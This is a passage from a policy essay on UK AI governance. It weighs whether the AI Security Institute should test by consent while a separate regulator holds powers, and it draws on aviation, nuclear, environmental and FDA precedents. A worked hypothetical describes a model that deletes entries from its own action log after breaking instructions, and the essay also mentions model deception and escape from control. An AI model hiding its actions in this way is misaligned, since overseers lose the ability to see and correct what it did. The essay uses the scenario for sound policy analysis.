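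This weakens the threat theory, but it doesn't make goodwill much safer, because the value of the help can change. Ritchie points out that companies currently get a useful free service, but expects them to have less incentive to cooperate as models become more dangerous. A company that the institute has told about a new risk may be liable for negligence if it releases the model anyway, so it may come to prefer not to be told. Ritchie fears that voluntary testing would then "fail when we need it most".

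The threat has since returned in a different form. In mid-October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the Business Secretary's rejection of compulsory testing in December. Perhaps ministers want a reserve power that wouldn't require every developer to submit every model. In the example's terms, such a power would make *r* large and keep *s* small, which is the combination that most encourages cooperation.

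#### When the law is passed

Once Parliament passes a mandate, developers have to provide what it specifies, and volunteering can no longer prevent it. They might then stop offering help the mandate doesn't require, such as an engineer's time or an early warning about a fault they don't have to report. So the theory gives some support to the fear that enforcement powers would reduce candour, though supporters of those powers are more likely to cite it.

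The loss of voluntary cooperation might be small. A developer under an access power would still want help with its safeguards. It could also face an approval power later, so it would have a reason to show that the milder law was enough. The law would mainly affect companies that were giving little or no access, which would have to give more. A company that was already giving more than the law required could respond by giving either more or less.

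### Could a British law have secured Mythos 5.1?

The events of September 2026 are the obvious example for anyone who thinks goodwill is fragile, but it was the White House that asked the developers to wait. Even if companies are unreliable, a British law might not have prevailed over a request from the American government.

Months earlier, the executive order of early June had provided for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. The threshold for which models the order covered was classified. Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed ten days later and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

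Parliament can write a law that applies to companies abroad, as the clause Smith describes would, but enforcing it would be more difficult. A British regulator could fine a developer's British business or restrict its sales in Britain, but it couldn't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American help. The Tony Blair Institute also warned in 2024 that enforcement would be complicated because of geopolitics and because developers know far more about their models than governments do.

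A statute could have helped considerably against a mere request from Washington. Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required it to share the model, which is a better excuse than a voluntary promise. RUSI similarly argues that common industry standards for access would leave a company better placed to resist political pressure, though they would not remove it. But the White House could have responded by turning its request into an export control, as it had shown in June that it could. Anthropic would then have faced two contradictory laws and would almost certainly have obeyed the American one, and a British regulator would have found it hard to justify fining the company for complying with its own government's ban.

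The wording of the law would matter too. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of operating in Britain, "a market of nearly 70 million people". If the condition applied separately to each model sold in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released that model only to American organisations. If it applied to the whole company, Anthropic would have had to provide access to Mythos 5.1 to keep selling its other models in Britain. That threat is much bigger but less believable, because ministers want hospitals and government offices to use these products and would be reluctant to switch them off over one missing specialised model.

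#### The option of launching late in Britain

A developer could also comply with a British law by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere. Suppose the law required the institute to have a model for 30 days before anyone in Britain could buy it, and a developer expected to earn £300 million worldwide in the first month, £15 million of it from British customers. Delaying the launch only in Britain would cost the developer £15 million, compared with about £300 million for delaying it everywhere, so it would launch on time in America and give the institute the model on the same day.

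The law would then have made early access worse. British customers would wait a month, and the institute would receive the model on the day of its American launch, although it has often received models earlier under the voluntary system. If the model helped criminals break into computer networks, criminals in other countries could already be using it against British ones. Ritchie accepts that banning a model in Britain would not keep out a pandemic started abroad with the model's help, but says many harms are more local. For example, a regulator could keep out a chatbot that is easily persuaded into sexual conversations with children.

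We don't know how often developers would choose this. When the American order arrived in June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to a University of Surrey press release. A planned delay is easier, and in September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an American-only launch, though only to a small set of approved organisations. For a product on general sale, a late British launch would give rivals a month to win customers.

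The developer could avoid the delay by giving the institute the model while American officials were still testing it. This would be little burden unless the American government insisted on finishing first. So a British access power would be easiest to enforce when the American government had no objection to British testing, which is also when the voluntary system works best. The power would make the most difference with a developer that was free to share a model but preferred not to, as was apparently the case with several in early 2024.

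American objections need a different remedy. The University of Surrey paper advises countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The need for such guarantees was clear before September. A July report by the Commons science committee, quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". But Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA after that summer's security incidents that the institute's partnership with the American government was "very robust".

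A guarantee from Washington would bind the government that interrupted British access. Britain would have to offer something in return, and its testers' skill is probably the best thing it can offer. Even then, a later president could abandon an informal agreement as easily as President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and a treaty would take years to negotiate.

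## The case for separating testing from enforcement

A third position would keep UK AISI as a technical partner without powers and give enforcement powers to another body. Supporters want engineers to keep telling the institute about faults, as they did in 2025, but also want someone to be able to demand a model or stop a release. Aviation and the American nuclear industry each have a pair of bodies that divide these roles in roughly this way. The British government's January 2025 plan, which SCL summarised, was similar.

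### *Guardrails for growth*

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls UK AISI's work "invaluable" and says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made it possible. The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen both.

The committee then lists ten gaps that voluntary cooperation has left open. Britain has no statutory access to models, no power to halt deployment, no definition of acceptable risk, no independent check on developers' safety claims, and no rule that developers must produce evidence of safety before release. Controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally are too weak. The committee also wants compulsory incident reporting, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, clearer liability, and better protection for whistleblowers.

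A testing institute can measure how often a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but whether one success in a hundred is tolerable is a political judgement. The committee says that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers informing them. If the testers also made these decisions, people who disliked a decision would have a reason to attack the measurements behind it.

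The committee also states that UK AISI is "not a regulator". It wants to protect voluntary cooperation but also wants statutory powers, and these aims are easiest to reconcile if a body other than the institute holds the powers. They don't strictly require this separation. ControlAI, for example, could accept all ten gaps and still want UK AISI to become the regulator.

One of the five broad approaches the committee recommends is a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty need not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but they would have to answer afterwards for any precautions they had failed to take. Without an approval requirement, engineers would have less reason to fear that a candid remark could block a launch, though the remark might still be used in court as evidence that the company knew about a danger.

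#### The October hearing

The committee questioned developers and the institute on 13 October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) said questions could include whether pre-release testing should be compulsory and whether firms would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour by a model. The witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows policy chiefs from all four companies, followed by Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, and two senior civil servants.

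Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said afterwards that the session had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed to keep people safe. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne adds that senior officials admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne wants new rules, so his summary is not neutral. But if the companies did disagree, it is a mistake to assume that all developers would respond to a new power in the same way. A company that already shares its prototypes might tolerate a separate regulator that another company would oppose.

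#### The government's answer so far

The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply should come by mid-January 2027. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said the government was looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses involving AI, but the statement did not settle who would receive the reports. A near miss harms nobody, so officials will seldom hear of one unless somebody chooses to tell them, and people would probably tell a technical partner more readily than a regulator.

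Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was much less open to legislation when he rejected compulsory testing on 6 December. He told the BBC that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Neither was arguing about which body should hold the powers, so the government has yet to respond publicly to the case for separation.

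### What kind of regulator

A separate regulator could have a broad or narrow remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one that covers the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A narrower regulator would be a small, flexible body that oversees only the most advanced AI development and works from broad principles. For example, Parliament might require developers to keep the risk of serious misuse low and to show how they do so. The regulator would issue guidance on what was good enough, and could revise it without a new act.

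This flexibility is useful because detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly, but it could also reduce candour. An engineer can usually tell whether a remark reveals a breach of a precise rule, but almost any bad test result might breach a broad principle, so a cautious company lawyer will advise the engineer to say nothing. A regulator that works from principles therefore needs stricter separation from the institute than one that enforces a short list of fixed requirements.

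Parliament could also introduce the powers in stages, starting with a duty to share information and adding a power to restrict releases later, if at all. At first a developer might have to give the regulator a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator could question the argument but couldn't block the model. Starting this way makes sense because researchers cannot yet certify a model as safe. A regulator that had already read 20 safety cases would also be less likely to make a bad decision about the next one.

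However, developers would write their first safety cases with the second stage in mind. Parliament could reduce this problem by promising that the regulator would never use an early safety case to restrict the model it described. A later Parliament could break the promise, but it would have to do so openly.

### One alarming finding under three arrangements

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June and gives it to the institute on 4 May. On 10 May, an engineer at the company notices that the model sometimes deletes entries from the log of its actions when it works alone on long tasks. It does this in 3 of 200 trials, each time after it has broken an instruction. The institute's standard tests do not cover this behaviour, and nobody outside the company knows.

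#### No powers

The engineer mentions the deletions on the weekly call with the institute. A specialist there suspects deletions are more common when the model can write and run its own programs. She tests the model that way and finds deletions in 40 of 200 trials. The developer's engineers, the testers and perhaps a few officials now know about the problem.

Only the developer can fix the problems an institute finds. The company will probably make a repair that takes a week and launch a better model on time, but if the repair takes three months, it may launch anyway and promise to watch the logs more closely. The institute can object and a minister can call the chief executive, but neither can stop the launch.

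#### One body that tests and approves

Now suppose the institute also decides whether the model may go on sale. The developer hands over the model and the results of every test the law requires, but none of those tests covers the logs. The engineer takes the finding to the company's lawyers, who conclude that 3 deletions in 200 trials are not a "serious" fault and that the company need not report them, so nobody mentions them on the next weekly call.

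The institute will learn about the deletions only if its own testers find them, and without the engineer's hint they may not. If they do, this arrangement is the fastest, because the people who understand the finding can refuse approval that afternoon without having to persuade another body.

Combining the roles would also cause problems unrelated to candour. A developer that challenged a refusal in court would probably demand to see the tests behind it, including the institute's secret questions. If the institute approved a model that later did harm, its staff would have a reason to play down the warning signs they had missed.

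#### Two separate bodies

Under the last arrangement, the institute tests by consent, and a regulator can demand models and halt releases. The developer sends the regulator its safety case and the required test results. The engineer tells the institute about the deletions, because a use restriction prevents the regulator from relying on that conversation. As before, the institute's specialist discovers the higher rate. The institute now knows about the fault but cannot act on it, and the regulator has not been told.

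If the company can fix the fault before 1 June, the regulator may never hear of it, and the outcome is the same as if no enforcement powers existed. If the fix would take three months and the company intends to launch anyway, the institute must decide whether the danger is serious enough to report it to the regulator.

Suppose it is. On 20 May the institute warns the developer that it will notify the regulator in three days, and on 22 May the developer reports the fault itself. The regulator demands the model, has the trials repeated, and lets the launch go ahead on condition that the company switches off the model's ability to run its own programs until the repair is ready. This takes about a week longer than a refusal by a single body, but the single body might never have heard about the deletions.

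### Rules that would keep the bodies apart

The engineer in the example spoke up because a legal rule limited what officials could do with the information. Putting the regulator in a different building would do little without such a rule, which has to be drafted carefully.

A weak use restriction would only stop the regulator from citing what a developer had told the institute. An institute official could still informally suggest where to look, and the regulator could then use its own access power to find the same information. A stronger restriction would also exclude evidence that the regulator found only because of such a tip. That would protect developers better, but a company could abuse it by telling the institute everything and then claiming that every later discovery came from those disclosures. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator use evidence if it could show that it would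 have obtained it anyway, for example from a test it requires of every developer. The regulator would have to keep records of how each inquiry began.

The law should also say who owns a joint discovery. In the example, the engineer made the first observation and the institute's specialist found the much higher rate. The American bill, H.R. 9363, leaves the status of such joint findings unclear. A rule that covered only the engineer's remark would protect very little.

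Confidentiality is a separate protection that keeps information from rivals, journalists and foreign governments. It would not reassure the engineer on its own, because a regulator can keep a secret and still act on it. It also makes an institute harder for Parliament to supervise, which is already a problem. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to de Zoete in September that a July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed until that week. One remedy would be for the institute to publish yearly, anonymous counts of the faults developers disclosed, the faults they repaired before release, and the findings it passed to the regulator.

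Protection for prompt disclosure applies when a developer reports a fault directly to the regulator. The law could say that a company that reported within 72 hours and hid nothing would not be fined. This would be a fairly small inducement, because the main deterrent to reporting is the risk of a delayed launch. The protection would help more if the regulator also had to decide within ten working days of a prompt report and consider a narrow remedy, such as switching off one feature, before holding back the whole model. A developer that concealed the fault would get neither concession.

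#### Exceptions for grave danger

A use restriction without exceptions would be very hard to defend. If the institute knew that a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus and that the developer was about to release it anyway, almost nobody would want the institute to keep quiet.

The exception has to be narrow enough for an engineer to predict when it applies. It might cover only findings that suggest a risk of mass casualties or of a model escaping human control, and only when the developer has declined to deal with the problem before release. The institute's director could be required to sign each notice and warn the developer first. An exception for anything "in the public interest" would cover almost every finding, and a company lawyer would be right not to rely on the restriction.

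Nobody can draft the exception precisely until the government fills the first gap on the committee's list by defining which risks are unacceptable. Without that definition, the institute's staff would have to make the judgement themselves in the last days before a launch, and separation is supposed to relieve testers of that kind of decision.

### Would developers treat the two bodies as one?

The main objection to separation is that it causes problems whether or not the institute shares its findings with the regulator. If the institute has to pass on grave findings, developers may treat the two as a single body and tell the institute as little as they tell the regulator. If the institute may not pass them on, the regulator has to act without the government's best evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's plan to let regulators use UK AISI's evidence has the first problem.

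The barrier doesn't have to be perfect. The company in the earlier example gains £3 million by being open with the institute, but would lose £20 million on average if a regulator heard about its fault. It will tell the institute about the fault as long as it thinks the regulator has less than a 15% chance of finding out, since 15% of £20 million is £3 million.

Such an average is misleading, however, because a developer knows what it has found before it decides whether to disclose it. It may put the chance that the regulator hears about an ordinary fault at 2%, but the chance is close to 100% for a fault that plainly falls under the exception. The objection is therefore correct that a clear exception would keep developers talking about ordinary faults but give them a reason to hide the grave ones, which the government most needs to know about.

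One reply is to make the exception cover the same dangers that developers must already report directly to the regulator. An honest company would then add little to its risk by telling the institute as well. A company willing to break the law would hide the danger from both, which is a real loss because it would have less reason to hide anything in a system without enforcement powers.

A second reply is that the regulator can gather its own evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for private testing firms, which the UK Accreditation Service would certify. The firms could use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. They were mainly concerned with government purchasing, but a regulator could also order a test from a certified firm. The regulator would then benefit from the institute's methods without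 access to any developer's secrets.

These firms would probably be good at finding familiar faults and worse at finding strange ones, like the deleted log entries, because nobody at the developer would have told them where to look. If developers paid them, they would also have a reason to please developers. The regulator could hire its own specialists instead, but it would compete for the same few people as UK AISI, which has just over 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, appeared at the October hearing as a co-founder of another organisation, Resolution.

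Developers also have to believe that the institute is separate from ministers. Inspections under the new clause that Smith describes would need skilled testers, and UK AISI is the obvious place to find them. If ministers sent the institute's staff to carry out compulsory inspections, the same tester might work with a developer in confidence one week and inspect it the next. A law that made the institute independent and barred its staff from compulsory inspections would make the separation much more credible.

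None of these rules would satisfy a developer or a foreign government that objected to British regulation altogether. Constantin cites a Guardian report that British officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator, even though the institute would not hold the new powers. If developers are the ones likely to withdraw, Parliament could offer them legal protection for what they tell the institute, in the same act that creates the regulator, but it has nothing similar to offer Washington.

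## First point of dispute: do firms tell less to a body that can punish them?

A separate regulator is worthwhile only if developers would tell a body with enforcement powers less than they tell an institute without them. Decades of evidence from older industries is mixed. American pilots would not report their mistakes to the aviation regulator until another agency began receiving the reports. American companies, however, seem more likely to admit breaking environmental rules after inspectors have visited them.

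### Pilots and the NASA reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to slides by NASA (2016). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) heard about the near miss at the time, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines.

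The FAA responded in 1975 with a scheme that invited pilots and others to report hazards and mistakes in return for immunity. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the scheme had received no reports after six months. The main pilots' union told the FAA that another body had to receive the reports, and suggested NASA, which does research on aviation but has no power over anyone's licence. According to an official history quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the move to NASA was meant to overcome fears that the FAA's scheme "would not provide genuine immunity".

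NASA's version opened in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, of which 1,407 contained safety-relevant information, according to the agency's first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

This comes fairly close to an experiment, because the same pilots were flying under the same rules and the FAA had offered immunity both times. The main change was who received the reports, but NASA also promised to remove names, the union now supported the scheme, and James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had fought inside the agency for strong immunity. The change of recipient probably explains much of the difference, though its exact share can't be determined.

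#### How immunity and anonymity work

Suppose a pilot climbs past the altitude a controller assigned. The pilot has ten days to send NASA a report, on a form with a detachable strip for a name and address. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back to the pilot, and keep no copy. They also remove anything else that could identify the people involved before adding the report to a database. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA sent 130 such alerts in the first quarter and had received responses to 108 by the time it reported.

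FAA rules forbid the agency from seeking the identity of anyone involved, and forbid NASA from releasing it. If the FAA learns about the incident in another way, such as from radar records, it can still open a case and record a violation, but a pilot who produces the stamped strip avoids a fine or a suspended licence. This immunity covers only inadvertent violations by people whom the FAA has not found in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes information about crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

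The FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979, after the scheme's first three years. Pilots kept reporting, though they could have seen the change as a betrayal. NASA had received over 1.3 million reports by 2016. It has now received over 2.3 million, and more than 10,000 arrive each month, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006) reports that, after 30 years, officials said nobody had breached a reporter's confidentiality or prosecuted a reporter solely because of a report. This long record of kept promises probably reassures nervous pilots more than the exact wording of the immunity does.

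#### What the pilots' case supports

The history of the reporting system is the best evidence that people tell less to a body that can punish them. It supports separating the collection of reports from enforcement, but it is a poor argument for having no regulator. The immunity matters to pilots only because the FAA can suspend their licences, and without that power many of them would have had much less reason to report.

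The scheme also protects individuals, whereas the debate about AI is mostly about companies. A company that reports a problem could put a £100 million product launch at risk, which is not a risk for a pilot who reports a wrong altitude.

We also don't know what share of their mistakes pilots report, or whether they leave out the worst ones. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, cite government auditors who found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring how well the system worked. Two million reports are better than none, but they are little evidence of whether people report the faults they most want to hide.

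### Nuclear operators and *Critical Mass*

The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years to interview staff, watch them work, and grade the plant. INPO cannot close a reactor or fine anyone. It relies on embarrassment, since chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and on financial pressure, since the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

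INPO also collects accounts of equipment failures and human errors, works out the causes, and sends reports to its members. During the 1980s it gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine operators and shut plants, on condition that the NRC did not publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the two sides litigated for eight years.

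The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC in August 1992, by seven votes to four. The reports drew on "candid comments and evaluations" from employees at the plants, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a legal publisher's summary.

The court had to decide what counted as "confidential" commercial information, which the act lets agencies withhold. Under a test from 1974, an agency could withhold a company's information if its release would make similar information harder to get in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The judges kept this test for information that companies had to provide. They created a test that was easier to meet for information provided voluntarily, which an agency could withhold if the provider would not customarily release it to the public.

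The campaigners argued that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, so it could make them compulsory whenever it liked, and the stricter test would then apply. The court accepted that the NRC had this power but held that the act did not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way gave the public the most information.

The NRC's preference for voluntary reports is interesting evidence because the NRC could have compelled the reports, whereas a regulator without that power has every reason to praise voluntary reporting. The NRC expected to learn more from reports that INPO gave it freely, but this was only an expectation, and it helped the NRC win a lawsuit. Nobody compared compelled reports with voluntary ones.

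The case also supports the argument about punishment less than it first appears to, because INPO was giving its reports to the NRC, which could punish INPO's members. It wanted to avoid publication, which would have exposed the reports to newspapers and opponents of nuclear power. However, employees spoke to INPO, which had no legal powers, and INPO's staff decided what to pass on. The NRC received their analysis of events rather than a record of what each employee had said.

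INPO's independence from the regulator also had drawbacks. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO helped force out the company's leaders only after the regulator had shown how serious the problem was. An AI institute may likewise learn a great deal from a company's staff while the company ignores its advice.

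#### The change in the law

In 2019, the Supreme Court removed much of the legal difference between information given voluntarily and information given under compulsion when it rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court left open whether the promise is always necessary. A 2016 amendment separately requires agencies to release information unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

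An American AI developer therefore has less reason than INPO did to insist on giving information voluntarily. If Congress created an access power and the agency promised confidentiality, the developer's trade secrets would probably be about as safe from a freedom of information request as they are now. This weakens one argument against compulsion, but it doesn't address the fear that officials will use the information against the developer.

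### Companies that report their own violations

Environmental regulation gives nearly the opposite result to aviation. Since 1995, under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly, correct them, and take steps to prevent more. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer these cases for criminal prosecution. Companies reported violations at nearly 3,500 facilities between 1997 and 2003.

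Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, used a large dataset on the policy and found that companies were more likely to report violations at a facility if regulators had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it, or singled it out for special scrutiny. Companies were also more likely to report when they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

The special scrutiny could be blunt. In one campaign, the EPA wrote to small steel mills warning that it and the states would increase inspections, but offering them a chance to correct problems first. The offer was open only to companies that told the EPA something it didn't yet know.

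In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to tell, an inspection would raise the chance of discovery, and a policy like the Audit Policy would reduce the penalty for disclosing a violation. Leniency works better alongside inspections, because a company that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to seek it.

#### Is it really the enforcement?

Inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect to find violations, and those facilities have more to report. Researchers can control for a facility's past record, but they can't see violations that a company knows about and has kept quiet, so some of the apparent effect of inspections may come from how well inspectors choose facilities.

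Other studies disagree about whether closer scrutiny leads firms to disclose more. Sarah Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007), on hazardous waste, found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations. Paul Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (2006) found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy over two years with a random sample of 551 others that regulators had caught breaking a law.

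That choice of comparison could hide an effect. Regulators usually have to inspect a company to catch it, so the companies in the second group had probably been inspected more than most. But this can't be the whole explanation. An earlier study by Stretesky and a colleague, which Toffel and Short describe, also used companies that regulators had caught as its comparison, yet it found more disclosure in industries and regions with high levels of inspection. That study covered only violations of the Clean Air Act.

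Evidence from financial regulation points more clearly the other way. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily corrected their published earnings after past wrongdoing. Companies were less likely to do this after formal sanctions, and more likely to do it under informal pressure from other firms in their industry. A company that corrects its earnings may face lawsuits and a fall in its share price, neither of which a regulator can waive. Enforcement may therefore prompt disclosure mainly when the regulator can make the consequences of disclosing much milder than those of getting caught.

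The finding about informal pressure is encouraging for AI, where a few companies watch each other closely. If one developer publishes an account of its agents misbehaving, its rivals' silence becomes more noticeable.

#### Companies mostly report small things

The larger problem with the EPA evidence is that companies typically disclosed minor violations, which more often concerned reporting than emissions (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). Some disclosures were more serious, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install pollution controls, but many companies seem to have used the policy to correct their paperwork.

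The policy itself encourages this. It excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment, as well as violations similar to others at the same facility within the past several years. A company with a leaking tank of poison therefore gets no reduced penalty for reporting it. The EPA had good reasons for these exclusions, since a polluter shouldn't escape punishment for poisoning a river by reporting it afterward. But because of them, we can't tell from the research whether enforcement brings out the findings that matter most.

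Disclosures were also rare. In 2005 companies disclosed violations at about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated, or about one in 730. Many of the others presumably had nothing to report, but it is hard to believe that this was true of all of them.

#### What reporting earned

Companies that came forward often got more than a smaller fine. A later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found that facilities that had committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the paper found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records.

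*Should you turn yourself in?* also found that disclosure led to fewer inspections, but in that study facilities with good records benefited less than those with poor ones. The two papers covered different laws, which may explain the difference. Both show that a regulator can reward openness, which gives an AI developer a reason to talk even to a body it fears. But an AI regulator should be careful about relaxing its checks on a developer with a poor record just because the developer has disclosed a few faults.

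### Early meetings with the Food and Drug Administration

Companies sometimes seek out a body that has the power to refuse them. Each year, makers of medical devices make thousands of requests to talk to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they have to apply to it.

A company can voluntarily send the FDA a "pre-submission", which describes a planned device or study and asks specific questions about it. The FDA replies in writing and, if the company wants, holds a meeting. Companies sent 3,843 of these requests in the year to September 2023 and 4,431 in the year to September 2025, an increase of about 15%, according to FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). The requests from the later year had led to 2,338 meetings by March 2026. For scale, MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's device centre received 21,780 submissions in 2025.

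The FDA does use its power to refuse applications. In the year to September 2023, its office for diagnostic tests accepted for review 20 applications for new types of device. It granted five and declined five, and the companies withdrew nine.

The meetings are popular because of this power. A company about to spend millions on a clinical trial wants to know whether the FDA will accept the trial's design. Without advice, it could run the wrong trial and lose a year or more. *FDA’s MDUFA report suggests pre-sub interactions increasing* (McCarty, 2025) describes device makers as increasingly keen to talk to reviewers, even though the extra work may push up the fees the industry pays the agency. If the FDA had no say over whether a product could go on sale, companies would have much less reason to seek its opinion of a trial.

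This is good evidence that an approval power can lead companies to consult a regulator early. It is much weaker evidence about how candid they are, because the FDA counts requests and meetings and has no way to count what companies leave out. A company chooses its questions, so it might ask whether a trial of 200 patients is enough without mentioning that the device overheated in an early experiment. The figures can't show how many companies would mention the overheating, though some surely would, since the FDA could reject the application if it discovered the problem later.

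The conversations are also quite formal. FDA guidance allows companies to meet the agency in person or by video, but they have to submit minutes afterwards. They did so within 15 days for about 81% of meetings arising from the 2025 requests. Minutes are useful if the two sides later disagree about what the FDA advised, but they also make engineers less likely to think aloud, as engineers could in the weekly calls between OpenAI and UK AISI in 2025.

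The wait for feedback would be a further obstacle for AI. The FDA took an average of about 62 days to give written feedback on the 2025 requests, and met its own deadlines in more than 97% of cases. That wait is tolerable for a device that takes years to develop, but an AI developer that releases several models a year would often finish a model before the feedback arrived. Advice about how to test a whole series of models might still arrive in time.

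### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing concealed a change to the 737 MAX, which shows that a regulator's strong approval power doesn't guarantee that firms will be candid, and can even give them a motive to hide information.

The FAA approves aircraft designs, and its Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much extra training pilots need when they move from an older version of a plane to a new one. Boeing wanted the group to require only a short computer course for the 737 MAX. Training in a flight simulator would have been much more expensive for airlines and made the plane harder to sell. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each plane if pilots needed simulator training.

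The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing first told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS would act only in a rare manoeuvre at high speed. The company later extended it to low speeds, including just after take-off. In November 2016, two Boeing technical pilots responsible for dealing with the group realised that the system had changed but didn't tell the group. The group still believed that MCAS would hardly ever operate, so it left the software out of its training report. As a result, the manuals for American airlines' pilots did not mention MCAS.

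A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned how far Boeing had extended MCAS only after the first crash.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. This included $1.77 billion for its airline customers, $500 million for the families of those who died, and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The department later found that Boeing had broken the agreement. A second settlement in 2025 added $243.6 million in fines, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and no court has found that either committed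 a crime.

The original fine equalled the amount that Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A company that compared only the saving and the fine would expect to gain by hiding the change unless it was certain of being caught. Boeing's total losses were many times larger, since regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. But the crashes caused those losses, and if the planes had kept flying safely, Boeing might never have paid anything for misleading the FAA.

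#### What the approval power did and did not cause

The Aircraft Evaluation Group could impose a costly requirement based on what Boeing told it, the situation that worries opponents of approval powers. The two pilots would have had less reason to mislead a purely advisory body. But the 737 MAX is a single, notorious case. Boeing and other manufacturers give the FAA a great deal of unwelcome information that never makes the news, so we can't tell from the 737 MAX how often approval powers lead to concealment.

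It also doesn't follow that passengers would have been safer if the FAA had lacked this power. Boeing could then have told airlines, without persuading any official, that pilots needed no simulator training. Even a regulator that a company can deceive is an obstacle, because the deception will sometimes fail.

The Boeing case also suggests a risk in dividing testing and enforcement between two bodies. According to the Justice Department, other Boeing employees did tell a different group of FAA officials that MCAS had changed. Those officials decided whether the plane met safety standards, but the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided on training, did not have the information. This happened within a single agency with no legal barrier between its offices. If an AI institute and a regulator had to keep information from each other, each could easily end up with only part of what it needed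 to recognize a danger.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

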